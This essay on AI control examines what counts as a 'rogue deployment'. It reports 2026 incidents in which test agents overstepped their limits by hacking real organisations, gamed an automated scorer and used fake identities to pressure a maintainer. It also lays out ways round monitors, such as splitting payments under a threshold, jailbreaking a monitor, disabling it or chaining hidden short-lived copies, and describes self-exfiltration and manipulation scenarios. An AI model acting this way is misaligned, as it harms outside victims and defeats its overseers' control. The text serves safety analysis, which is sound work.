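Classifying a short run as targeted sabotage makes it easier to overlook what the run could lead to. In Shlegeris's scenario, an AI uses an hour of unmonitored computing to search for a longer-lasting foothold. If it succeeds, the first run counts as targeted sabotage and the second as persistent rogue deployment, even though the second happened only because of the first. A company that estimated the two risks separately might give too little weight to the chance of one leading to the other.

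In its April report, Anthropic argues that monitoring might catch the launch of a rogue deployment in time, but makes an exception for attacks that can do great damage quickly, such as copying the weights out or tampering with the monitoring itself. An AI might need only a brief rogue deployment for those.

A limit on duration also depends on what counts as one run. An AI that started 30 hidden copies in turn, each lasting a day, would get a month of unmonitored work without any copy lasting "a few days". If each copy passed its plans to the next, it would make more sense to treat the series as one persistent deployment, since the AI could use the whole month and the company's slower defences would have that long to detect it.

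### Subverted or merely inadequate?

Under all five tests, the case of a monitor that an AI always fools is not a rogue deployment, but Collman thought it would be reasonable to call it one. He distinguished three things that might be true of a safeguard: it appears to be in effect, it is running as designed, and it provides the safety the developer wanted. A monitor that approves everything because of a jailbreak meets only the first two conditions. If a safeguard must also meet the third to count as present, this monitor is absent, and the case can be called a rogue deployment.

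Shlegeris lists long-lasting jailbreaks among the ways a catastrophe could happen without a rogue deployment. Collman couldn't see how to distinguish a safeguard that failed because the developer specified or built it badly from one that had been subverted.

In a hypothetical case, a company's monitor flags any payment over $100 by an agent, and one agent makes 5,000 payments of $99. If the agent was buying something that happened to cost $99, the rule was inadequate. If it had worked out the rule and split up a large payment, it subverted the monitor. The payments are identical in both cases, so the company would have to know the agent's reasoning to tell which one occurred.

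The architecture test avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions or on whether the safeguard works. In both versions of the example, the monitor reads every payment in the system the company designed, so neither is a rogue deployment. A company could apply the test by comparing what is running with what it authorised, without first deciding whether its monitor was right about each payment. This is useful in practice because a company whose monitor was being fooled would struggle to tell.

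The test is less helpful for deciding how large a change makes the architecture fundamentally different. An agent might turn off the monitor by changing a single setting. Greenblatt counts disabling monitors as a way to create a rogue internal deployment, even though nearly all of the system remains as the company designed it. Another agent might get the same freedom by finding a phrase that makes the monitor approve everything, which changes nothing in the system. The two cases fall on opposite sides of the line, but the company is equally unlikely to catch what either agent does next.

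Collman said the reply had clarified the distinction, but he still saw a basic similarity between all cases in which a model runs without fully working safeguards. The model becomes much freer to act whether it has started a rogue deployment or subverted a safeguard in an ordinary one.

He seems to be right on this point, since a monitor's failures are correlated if it fails every time for the same reason. Shlegeris's line is more useful for deciding what to repair. A company whose monitor was fooled needs a better monitor or an additional one. If an AI has gone around the monitor, improving it won't help until the company finds the hidden run and closes the route the AI used. But a case isn't necessarily less dangerous because it falls on the "no rogue deployment" side of the line.

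### A wider class: violated security invariants

Greenblatt deals with many of the borderline cases by treating rogue deployments as one kind of violation of internal security invariants. A security invariant is a well-defined security property that an AI company needs to maintain. For example, the company might need to ensure that monitors cover every internal agent at all times, that models never run outside its servers, that agents have only the permissions it gave them, and that nobody trains an AI to evade the monitors. Violations, many of which require no hacking, also include an agent carrying out a large training run without declaring it or interfering with an experiment it isn't supposed to influence.

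With the broader class of invariant violations, a company doesn't have to decide how many safeguards must be missing before a deployment is rogue. A run with one safeguard weakened violates an invariant if the company had specified that the safeguard should always be on. The agent with extra permissions, the employee's unmonitored run and the hidden copy that lasts two hours also count as violations, though the four cases differ in seriousness.

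The class also keeps the feature that made rogue deployments important to Shlegeris's argument. Most of these violations are concentrated failures, which take only a few bad actions. Permission escalation belongs with rogue deployments because the company may get very few chances to stop either one.

Greenblatt describes his categories as "somewhat fuzzy and overlapping". An AI that sends the company's secret algorithms to an outsider has breached the company's security, but no AI is running with fewer constraints as a result. He calls this a less central example, and says it could sometimes look more like sabotage or a harmful side effect. He also describes a spectrum between failures that take a few actions and failures that take many. One kind of failure can also cause another. For example, an AI that sabotages the company's security work makes later breaches easier.

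A fooled monitor is also hard to classify under this scheme. Greenblatt counts jailbreaks that fully bypass the control measures as violations. But if a monitor reads everything and approves it all, the invariant that monitors cover every agent still holds. For the jailbreak to violate an invariant, the company would need one such as "no agent can reliably fool the monitor", which is harder to define precisely and much harder to check. Collman's difficulty therefore remains, but it now concerns which invariants a company can usefully write down.

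The class is also narrower than Shlegeris's in one respect, because Greenblatt says internal security invariants can be violated only in internal or otherwise privileged use. An ordinary customer who found the same jailbreak would not violate such an invariant, even if the company's monitor failed in the same way.

### The definition depends on what the developer chose

The same event, involving the same model, could count as a rogue deployment at one company but not at another. Suppose one company requires a monitor for every internal agent and the other requires none. At each company, an agent starts a helper that no monitor covers. By Shlegeris's definition, only the first company has a rogue deployment, because the second doesn't monitor its other agents either.

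The second company is less safe, but it might report no rogue deployments. The first could reduce its count to zero by dropping its rule. Counting rogue deployments can help a company track its own progress while its rules stay the same, but it is a poor way to compare companies. Greenblatt's invariants have the same weakness, because a company that maintains fewer of them has fewer to violate.

The line is hardest to draw for a developer with no safeguards. Shlegeris's definition assumes that the developer has some, so if it has none, one could argue that all of its runs are rogue or that none are. Neither answer is very useful. More importantly, a scheming AI at such a company wouldn't need to start a rogue deployment, since it would already have the freedom that one would give it.

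METR's definition works better here, because it doesn't depend on safeguards. Even at a company with no monitors, an agent that secretly started another without permission would have created a rogue deployment, while an agent that an employee started openly would not be one. But the classification then depends on how much people know and what they have permitted. Nobody at a large AI company knows about every agent it is running, so "human knowledge" has to mean something weaker, perhaps that someone could find the agent in the company's records. And if a company gave its agents general permission to start others, one of them could start thousands without creating a rogue deployment.

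Open-weight models are also hard to classify. A copy running on someone else's server has none of the developer's monitors, which suggests a rogue deployment. But for Shlegeris, a safety measure has to apply to every deployment, and a developer that has published the weights no longer has a monitor that could do so.

When a developer gives away a model's weights, every copy starts with the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. If that training counts as a safety measure, an unaltered copy on a stranger's server has its safety measures in place, and it becomes a rogue deployment if the stranger trains the refusals away. This reading is possible, but it doesn't fit well with Shlegeris's account, in which a rogue deployment begins when something goes wrong, because here the developer released the weights deliberately.

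The other tests mostly don't count the model's run on the stranger's server as a rogue deployment. Greenblatt's stricter wording and Anthropic's pathway both concern a company's own systems, and the stranger knows about the run and permits it. The result under METR's test would change if the model started more agents on the server without telling the stranger.

An escape would matter less once the weights were public, but Greenblatt would still consider it bad because he would prefer that people, not rogue AIs, run the model. He adds that if rogue AIs were already competing for whatever money such AIs can make, one more escaped copy would probably not earn enough to run many copies of itself.

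Even a company with extensive safeguards may not have a clear baseline for judging whether a run is rogue. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August 2026 report describes monitors that read only a sample of some internal traffic and exclude some non-coding uses, though the company logs most of what it excludes. An agent can therefore do authorised work that no monitor reads. To decide whether such a run is rogue, an investigator would need to know what Anthropic's rules required for that kind of work at the time.

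The rules will also change. Anthropic plans to reach a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it keeps logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for problems. An unlogged run would then break a rule that didn't apply to it before. The company could report more rogue deployments because its standards had risen, even if its agents were behaving no worse.

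## Were the AI test escapes of 2026 rogue deployments?

Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that AI agents taking a hacking test had acted against real people or organisations. None of these test runs is known to have been a rogue deployment by most of the definitions in use, although headlines called OpenAI's agents "rogue". The testers had removed so many safeguards that the agents already had much of the freedom a rogue deployment would have given them. A less publicised accident inside Anthropic comes closer to being a rogue deployment.

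### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because a refusal reveals little about a model's hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model, and that some of these may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for another way to pass, and some found they could leave each other messages on a shared internal server. On 8 July they used that server to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran commands on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private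 collections of code.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answer to any task. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they got it, and most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the scorer. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned task.

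OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared server. OpenAI rebuilt the server with some fixes and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The company didn't connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

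This case weakens the argument that an AI is likely to be caught if it has to take many actions. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. If OpenAI had had an independent 0.1% chance of catching each one, the chance of missing them all would have been about 1 in 44 million. OpenAI caught none of them at the time, because it had no monitor reading these agents' reasoning. When its staff noticed earlier misbehaviour, they let the tests continue. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it expanded that monitoring after learning what the attack looked like.

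### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner, Irregular. The usual classifiers and misuse monitoring were deliberately off, so the main remaining protection was the lack of internet access, which an open connection that nobody knew about had removed.

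The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it carried on anyway. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
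- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for the third model but much less so for Opus 4.7. The company also warns against inferring a trend from three uncontrolled cases.

The earliest incident dates from April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either. According to a security blogger's reading of the company's risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's monitor read 0.2% of this kind of traffic, or about one request in 500. Mowshowitz uses the episode against Anthropic's claim that its monitoring would reveal a dangerous model, since the company found the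 open connection only after OpenAI's news prompted it to check.

### AISI's 19 actions

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and had the developers' hacking filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one challenge across seven models. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs.

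In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, the sealed environment that separated the test from AISI's other systems.

Nine runs in 43 is a high rate, but it may overstate how often Mythos 5 would begin to misbehave this way by itself. One agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent. Mistakes in some prompts also led agents to think the task had no permitted solution. These mistakes can't fully explain the misbehavior, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

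AISI had no live monitoring of the test. Its general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff ended all the runs within about an hour. A second testing organisation disclosed similar cases on the day AISI published, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### Unmonitored agents on a sensitive cluster

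*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the accident inside Anthropic, which didn't involve a test. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of linked computers that held very sensitive resources. Anthropic wasn't logging this employee's use of AI or covering it with automated monitors. Out-of-date instructions led the agent to start several helper agents, or sub-agents, with their permission checks switched off. People found out when one sub-agent deleted a large number of jobs on the cluster.

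Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but the company has no monitoring record to confirm this. Controls it has since added would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. The monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of the sensitive clusters.

People were mainly responsible, because they had left the employee's work unmonitored and had never updated the instructions. A model started the sub-agents, but it was following those instructions, and there is no sign that it was trying to avoid oversight. The case resembles Shlegeris's lazy employee, except that nobody seems to have decided to skip anything.

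The same risk report covers two other lapses, both involving contractors. In April, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. They were unauthorised users of copies that Anthropic was already running, and they never had the weights. In the other lapse, the one The Next Web reported, contractor traffic ran without bioweapon filters for eleven months. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no concerning misuse. Neither lapse involved a model acting outside its limits, so both belong with ordinary misuse and missing safeguards.

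### The verdicts

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | AISI's test | Anthropic's sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did someone authorise the run? | Yes | Yes | Yes | The task, yes; the missing checks, only through old instructions |
| What happened to the safeguards? | Filters off on purpose; agents got around the isolation | Filters and misuse monitoring off on purpose; isolation missing by mistake | Filters off and internet on, both on purpose | No logging or monitoring; permission checks off by mistake |
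| Was anyone watching? | Security staff saw earlier warnings but let the tests continue | No | Only general security monitoring | No |
| Did a copy of the model run anywhere unsanctioned? | None reported | None reported | None reported | The sub-agents ran without monitoring or permission checks |
| How long did it go unnoticed? | Nine days from the start of the break-in | Up to about three months | Up to three days | Not reported |

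The programs that OpenAI's agents ran on dozens of Hugging Face's machines were ordinary software that carried out the agents' commands, not unsanctioned copies of the model. As far as anyone has reported, the model's weights stayed where OpenAI had put them, and so did the computation that produced each command. OpenAI could therefore end the agents' part in the attack by stopping its own test, which would not have worked if a copy of the model had been running on Hugging Face's chips.

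The next table applies the definitions to each case. The verdicts are inferences from the wording.

| Definition | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | AISI's test | Anthropic's sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measures absent (Shlegeris) | Arguable once the isolation failed | Arguable from the start | Probably not | Probably |
| Different architecture (reply to Collman) | No | Probably not | No | Unclear |
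| Completely unmonitored and untracked (Greenblatt) | No | No | No | Possibly |
| Persistent, with reduced safeguards (Anthropic) | None known | No | No | No sign that it was persistent |
| No human knowledge or permission (METR) | No | No | No | Depends on whether old instructions count as permission |

Shlegeris's definition is the hardest to apply because it counts only safety measures that cover every run of the model. Developers lift the filters for hacking tests and isolate only those tests, so strictly speaking neither measure counts. A more useful reading combines them into one rule, that every run must have either filters or isolation. Anthropic comes close to stating this rule when it says that testing without the usual safeguards is safe only with appropriate containment.

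Under that rule, OpenAI's runs lost their safety measures when the agents reached the internet, and Anthropic's runs lacked them from the start, including the thousands in which Claude did nothing wrong. AISI had accepted open internet access as a reasonable risk, so none of its intended safety measures were missing. The definition therefore fits Anthropic's misconfigured tests better than AISI's tests, although an agent at AISI did something more disturbing than much of what Claude did in Anthropic's.

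Some of the public argument over the word "rogue" was about whether OpenAI's agents had rebelled, which a rogue deployment in Shlegeris's sense does not require. Alan Woodward, an expert quoted by Scientific American, denied that the agents had really run amok. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, argued in July that agents built to hack had simply hacked, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. OpenAI's timeline supports him on the sloppiness, but the later finding that agents knew the attack was outside their task makes the rest of his account harder to accept.

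### Authorised runs that go too far

These tests fit neither of Shlegeris's classes well, because in both classes all the safeguards are in place at the start. The testers had removed many safeguards before the agents began, so the agents had less to get past at every stage.

AISI describes the type broadly, as harm from capable agents in research or privileged settings that go beyond what people authorised. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls it "genie behavior". The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* sorts the incidents by signs of lost control, such as an agent acquiring resources without permission. These labels describe how an agent behaves, and it could behave that way with every safeguard running or with none, so they don't help in counting the developer's chances to catch it.

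A third class is possible, but it would need its own boundary, since a company can remove one safeguard or nearly all of them. It is simpler to keep two classes and ask how much protection is left in any authorised run. A run with little protection left resembles a rogue deployment in how freely the agent can act, but people can end it more easily. Neither OpenAI nor AISI had to find a hidden copy of the model first. OpenAI began shutting down its tests less than six hours after the alert of 19 July, and AISI took about an hour.

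Because safeguards were missing, the incidents are also limited evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack the systems around them in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software customers get. So the break-in is poor evidence that the company's full safeguards would fail. These cases also can't test Shlegeris's claim that a catastrophe would probably involve a rogue deployment, because none of them was a catastrophe and the agents were trying to pass a test.

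These are also only the cases that somebody found, through an alert, a victim's announcement, a search of old records or a set of missing jobs, so they would not include a well-hidden rogue deployment.

### Did anything persist at OpenAI?

OpenAI's agents did more inside the company than the attack on Hugging Face required. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the shared server. Agents also took control of a cluster in OpenAI's research systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. That much access might well be enough to start an unmonitored copy of a model.

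In a post quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that the public evidence was consistent with the agents having set up persistent rogue internal deployments, or even having copied out their own weights. He doubted that they had, because he thought the consequences would already be obvious. OpenAI's technical report doesn't address whether any agent copied weights, and the inquiry by Wijk and colleagues excluded everything after 13 July.

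Patel's reason for doubt is weak, since a hidden deployment might have no obvious consequences for months. A better reason is that activity on the main message board dwindled after OpenAI's scheduled runs ended, which suggests that the agents depended on the company to keep launching them. An agent trying to pass its current test also had little use for a copy that would keep running afterwards. After the incident, OpenAI rebuilt the cluster, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and by 25 July had stopped all use of the research model.

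Agents in both the OpenAI and AISI tests did leave behind messages, tools or accounts that later agents picked up, so a project could continue for days even though each agent was in a separate, authorised run. Some of this behaviour may also have persisted in the weights of OpenAI's research model, which had trained during the weeks when agents were already using an improvised message board and was sometimes rewarded for probing the systems around it. Mowshowitz describes this as an incidental corruption of the training process. It is a mild, accidental version of an AI corrupting its successor, and it required neither a scheming AI nor a rogue deployment.

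Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher who took part in the inquiry, expected in late August that agents would probably be able to establish a covert, persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months, according to Platformer. She thought another jump in their ambition, cooperation and deceptiveness might make them try very hard to maintain one. The incident supports her forecast about ability more strongly than her forecast about motive. Hundreds of agents coordinated an attack over several days, but OpenAI found that they directed their deception almost entirely at the automated scorer and showed little sign of trying to fool people.

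## What does the distinction change in safety arguments and control research?

A developer that wants to use a powerful model has to argue that it won't lead to catastrophe by either route. In his Redwood Research post, Shlegeris proposes a safety case with a claim for each:

1. While the safety measures are in place, the AI won't directly cause a catastrophe.
2. While the safety measures are in place, no rogue deployment will happen.

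Together the claims resemble a proof by induction. The model starts out under safeguards, it can't do anything catastrophic while under them, and nothing that happens during that time leads to it running without them. The developer doesn't have to argue that an unmonitored copy would be harmless, which might well be false. But the argument only applies if the model starts out under the safeguards. OpenAI had switched off many safeguards before its agents attacked Hugging Face during tests, so a case of this form for the company's ordinary deployments wouldn't have covered those tests.

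### Why the argument starts where inability ends

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that an AI is safe, and compare them to reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond:

- **Inability:** the robber is an infant.
- **Control:** the robber is in jail.
- **Trustworthiness:** the robber doesn't steal.
- **Deference:** the head of the security service says the diamond is secure. For AI, this means relying on the judgement of a credible AI adviser.

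An inability argument must show that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, including on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. It therefore already covers rogue deployments, such as a stolen copy of the model. Once developers can no longer make this argument, they need Shlegeris's two claims. That may happen just as models become most useful, since Clymer and colleagues expect that an AI able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities.

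The developer can then turn to control. For the robber, that means showing both that he can't get the diamond from his cell and that he can't leave the cell. Clymer and colleagues expect much of the second task to be done first, because they make secure weights a prerequisite of any control argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) similarly gives an example control argument in which one premise is that nobody will steal the weights.

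Secure weights are not enough to rule out a rogue deployment, because one can run on the company's own servers. One goal in Clymer and colleagues' example of a full safety case is that all the weights stay on those servers, and a rogue internal deployment would not violate it. Another of their examples addresses this danger by also requiring good monitoring of what the model does on the servers. Shlegeris's version makes the absence of rogue deployments a main claim, which the developer has to defend with separate evidence.

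A developer could also support both claims by arguing that the model is trustworthy and wouldn't start a rogue deployment even if it could. That argument wouldn't cover employees or hackers, who might start one themselves.

### Adding up the risk

The two routes exclude each other, so a developer can add their probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe without a rogue deployment) + P(rogue deployment) × P(catastrophe given a rogue deployment)

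Suppose, with invented numbers, that over a year a company has a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe without a rogue deployment and a 2% chance of a rogue deployment. If a rogue deployment would lead to a catastrophe 10% of the time, the total risk of catastrophe is 0.1% + 2% × 10% = 0.3%. Two thirds of that risk comes from rogue deployments, although the company probably won't have one. Halving either the chance of a rogue deployment or the chance that one ends in catastrophe would reduce the total to 0.2%. Halving the risk without a rogue deployment would reduce it only to 0.25%.

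Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as an example of an acceptable limit on risk. This company's risk is three times that, and preventing every rogue deployment would only reduce it to 0.1%.

The 2% could come from a further calculation. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of seriously trying to start a rogue deployment, and each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of getting the AI caught. If it keeps trying, Clymer and colleagues' formula puts its chance of succeeding before it is caught at 5 / (5 + 20), or 20%. Multiplying that by the 10% chance that it seriously tries gives 2%. They warn that an AI may learn from failures that nobody notices, and suggest measuring how often it succeeds only after letting it practise. The formula also assumes that the company stops all its AIs as soon as it catches one, whereas OpenAI let its hacking tests continue after several warnings.

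Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the sum:

| Evidence | Catastrophe without a rogue deployment | A rogue deployment starts | It then causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model behaves when it has a chance to do harm | Yes | Yes, if the AI would be the one to start it | Yes, unless someone retrains the copy |
| How often monitors catch bad actions | Yes | Yes | Little |
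| Limits on access to weights and on outgoing data | Little | Yes | Little |
| How well the model can carry out long, secret plans | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Whether the company can find and shut down a hidden copy | No | Little | Yes, if the copy is internal |

METR's assessment is relevant to both factors in the second half of the sum. It found that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, which is a reason not to set the chance of one near zero. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) quotes the more reassuring finding that agents in February and March couldn't have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. But the company would have to suspect something before it investigated.

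A developer would also need a plan for responding to a rogue deployment. Guidelight AI Standards, a group that promotes safe practices in AI development, looked for published containment plans at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Such a plan sets out whose access the company will revoke when a model tries to escape control, who may keep working with the model, and when to shut it down completely. According to Inc. Russia, most of the five had published no such plan. OpenAI scored best and told reporters that it had already used its procedure. The study covered only public documents, so it is weak evidence about how well the companies would respond. One lawyer suggested that they might keep their plans private because a company that broke a specific public promise could face a lawsuit.

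One test can affect several estimates in a safety argument, so its result is easy to count twice. If a model ignores a fake opportunity to copy its weights, it may have good aims, or it may have recognised the test. A developer shouldn't count the result as evidence of good aims and then again as independent evidence that the safeguards work.

The last factor is the chance of a catastrophe *given* that a rogue deployment has happened, and that condition makes it easy to underestimate too. Suppose the company thinks its model is equally likely to be poor or good at hiding what it does. If the model is poor at hiding, it has a 0.2% chance of starting a rogue deployment, and a rogue deployment would lead to a catastrophe 1% of the time. If it is good at hiding, the figures are 3.8% and 19%. These average 2% and 10%, as before, but nearly all the chance of a rogue deployment comes from the case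 where the model hides well, so the true chance of a catastrophe given a rogue deployment is about 18%. The total risk is then 0.46% instead of 0.3%. Anthropic's August risk report relies heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. If that claim is wrong, several of the report's other estimates are too low at the same time.

### What the sum leaves out

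A safety case usually covers one company's models for a limited period. Both of Shlegeris's claims could hold even if a model corrupted its successor, so the developer would have to extend the first claim to cover harm a model causes through later models.

A company could reduce its own sum to zero by never running a powerful model, but this might not make the world much safer, because a less careful competitor's model could still cause the catastrophe. The sum also leaves out how a model's work might reduce other risks.

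Tests of single agents can miss what many agents might do together. Clymer and colleagues describe AIs that all attack at once, before the developer can tighten its safeguards in response to a first attempt. They also imagine AIs that help run hospitals or power grids and threaten to stop working unless the developer helps them copy their weights out. Both add to the total risk, but a company that had tested only one agent with one monitor would have little basis for estimating them.

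### Who should own the second claim

Shlegeris writes that people often expect safety staff to prevent catastrophes that happen while the safeguards are in place, and leave rogue deployments to security staff. He thinks safety staff should treat both as their problem, at least for AI control. Models that write software and develop other models inside a company will probably need access that they could use to start a rogue deployment, so the people who decide what an agent may do also affect how easily it could start one.

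A scheming agent is already inside the system, with permissions that someone gave it for good reasons. The usual division between security and safety teams might work if the only threat were an outsider breaking in, but with a scheming agent it leaves gaps if each team assumes the other has covered them. Security staff may not know how such a model behaves when it is stuck on a task, and safety staff may not know which machines can reach the weights.

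The law already mixes the two subjects. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to protecting against insider threats, including models that copy out their own weights. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

Some of the evidence may still be worth handling separately. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies publish a summary of the risk from misbehaving AIs but give regulators the details of their defences against insiders in a confidential annex, because publishing those details could help a malicious employee. This is compatible with Shlegeris's proposal, since safety staff could be responsible for the whole argument without publishing all of it or doing all the security work.

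### Would defences against people be enough?

Shlegeris suggested that guarding against insiders and hackers might mostly suffice against human-level scheming AIs. He was thinking of companies that nobody could persuade to take scheming seriously. Such companies still have ordinary reasons to protect themselves from people. In October 2026, for example, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #190* that OpenAI had caught an employee planting a physical bug.

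The defences overlap most for a rogue external deployment, because a limit on outgoing data works the same way whether a spy, a hacker or the model is copying the weights. They overlap somewhat less for a rogue internal deployment, since an agent may need far more access to the company's chips than most employees do. They overlap least for a catastrophe under the safeguards, because checks on who can log in won't stop a model from slowly sabotaging the safety research it was asked to do. So the suggestion is much more plausible for the second claim of the safety case than for the first.

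A commenter, who took the remark as partly a joke, objected that these defences might work for only several months, until AIs slightly better at scheming convinced employees to give them more privileges. The suggestion works only if the company is stubborn about everything. A company that ignores warnings about scheming may be biased towards trusting its AI, which would make it easy for the AI to persuade.

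*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) proposes a separate part of the safety case for this possibility. The developer could argue that the model can't manipulate staff into helping it copy out its weights, that safeguards would defeat the attempt, or that the model is trustworthy and wouldn't try. Many security rules against human insiders would still help. For example, if two people must approve access, the AI would have to persuade both. But employees who use the same AI every day could come to trust it for the same reasons, so the second approval may add less protection than it seems to.

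### How quickly somebody has to look

The number of bad actions a failure requires also affects when a company should review them. In his Redwood Research post on ranking threats, Greenblatt argues that the company should sometimes block a suspicious action until someone has reviewed it if the concern is a concentrated failure, which requires only a few bad actions. For failures spread over many actions, the company can usually let the work continue and review it later, because nothing very bad is likely to happen quickly.

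Review speed matters when actions are blocked until they are reviewed. If a company's agents take a million actions a day and it holds one in every thousand, a five-minute wait for each delays the agents by a total of about 83 hours a day, while an eight-hour wait delays them by 8,000. The company also has to choose the right few actions to hold. When a failure is spread over many bad actions, the company can tolerate missing most of them, provided it would recognise one when it saw it.

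However, a single seriously harmful action doesn't always need blocking. A commenter on the post objected that the company can catch a bad batch of training data at any time before training starts. The objection seems right, and it distinguishes how many actions the harm takes from how long the company has to undo it, which Greenblatt's rule tends to combine.

| | The harm soon becomes irreversible | The company has time |
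|---|---|---|
| **Few actions** | An agent copies the weights out: review before the action | An agent adds bad training data: review before training |
| **Many actions** | Thousands of agents attack at once: pause them together | A model slants its translations for two years: review samples afterwards |

Most rogue deployments belong in the top left, which is why Greenblatt's rule works well for them. Cases in the bottom left are hard for any reviewer to judge, because each action may look minor until the company sees how many there are. For the training data, meeting a deadline matters more than replying quickly, but somebody has to make sure the review happens before the company trains on the data.

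### What control research should work on first

Greenblatt ranks the goals of AI control roughly as follows:

1. Prevent or catch rogue internal deployments.
2. Get useful, unsabotaged work out of AIs on tasks that people can check reasonably well.
3. Prevent or catch other security failures, including self-exfiltration.
4. Prevent substantial manipulation of people.
5. Make it harder for AIs to sandbag in tests of their abilities or to manipulate experiments on them.
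6. Get useful work on tasks that are much harder to check, such as conceptual research and strategic advice.
7. Prevent very large side effects, such as terrorism or hacking other organisations.

Greenblatt's list, which isn't ordered by severity, puts terrorism last partly because he thinks it may be very easy to prevent when the AI isn't in a rogue deployment. Useful work ranks high because he hopes the dangerous period will end with people handing over to trustworthy AIs that are more capable than humans. That will take a great deal of safety research, so within the second goal he puts easily checked safety research first, ahead of other software work and of projects such as defence against biological weapons.

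This order assumes the developer would spend substantial effort on the problem and could pause for about six months to reduce the risk from misaligned AI. If the developer were less willing, Greenblatt would rank getting useful work from AIs above preventing rogue internal deployments, because preventing them might not be feasible. If a pause of more than five years seemed likely, preventing self-exfiltration might rank above getting useful work, though he would still want AIs to do work that helps prevent escapes.

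It is hard to tell which of these cases applies to a real company. Axios reported in August 2026 that Anthropic wasn't slowing its development broadly, even though it had just raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment. That makes it worth planning for a company that is less willing to pause, though it doesn't establish that Anthropic would refuse a six-month pause if it found stronger evidence of danger.

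Control research has so far focused more on the first goal than the second. Redwood's original paper on AI control was mostly about catastrophes that involve a rogue deployment, and concentrated failures are technically simpler to study. The human auditors who looked for sabotaged safety research did poorly, which suggests that the second goal needs at least as much attention, especially at a company that couldn't or wouldn't slow down.
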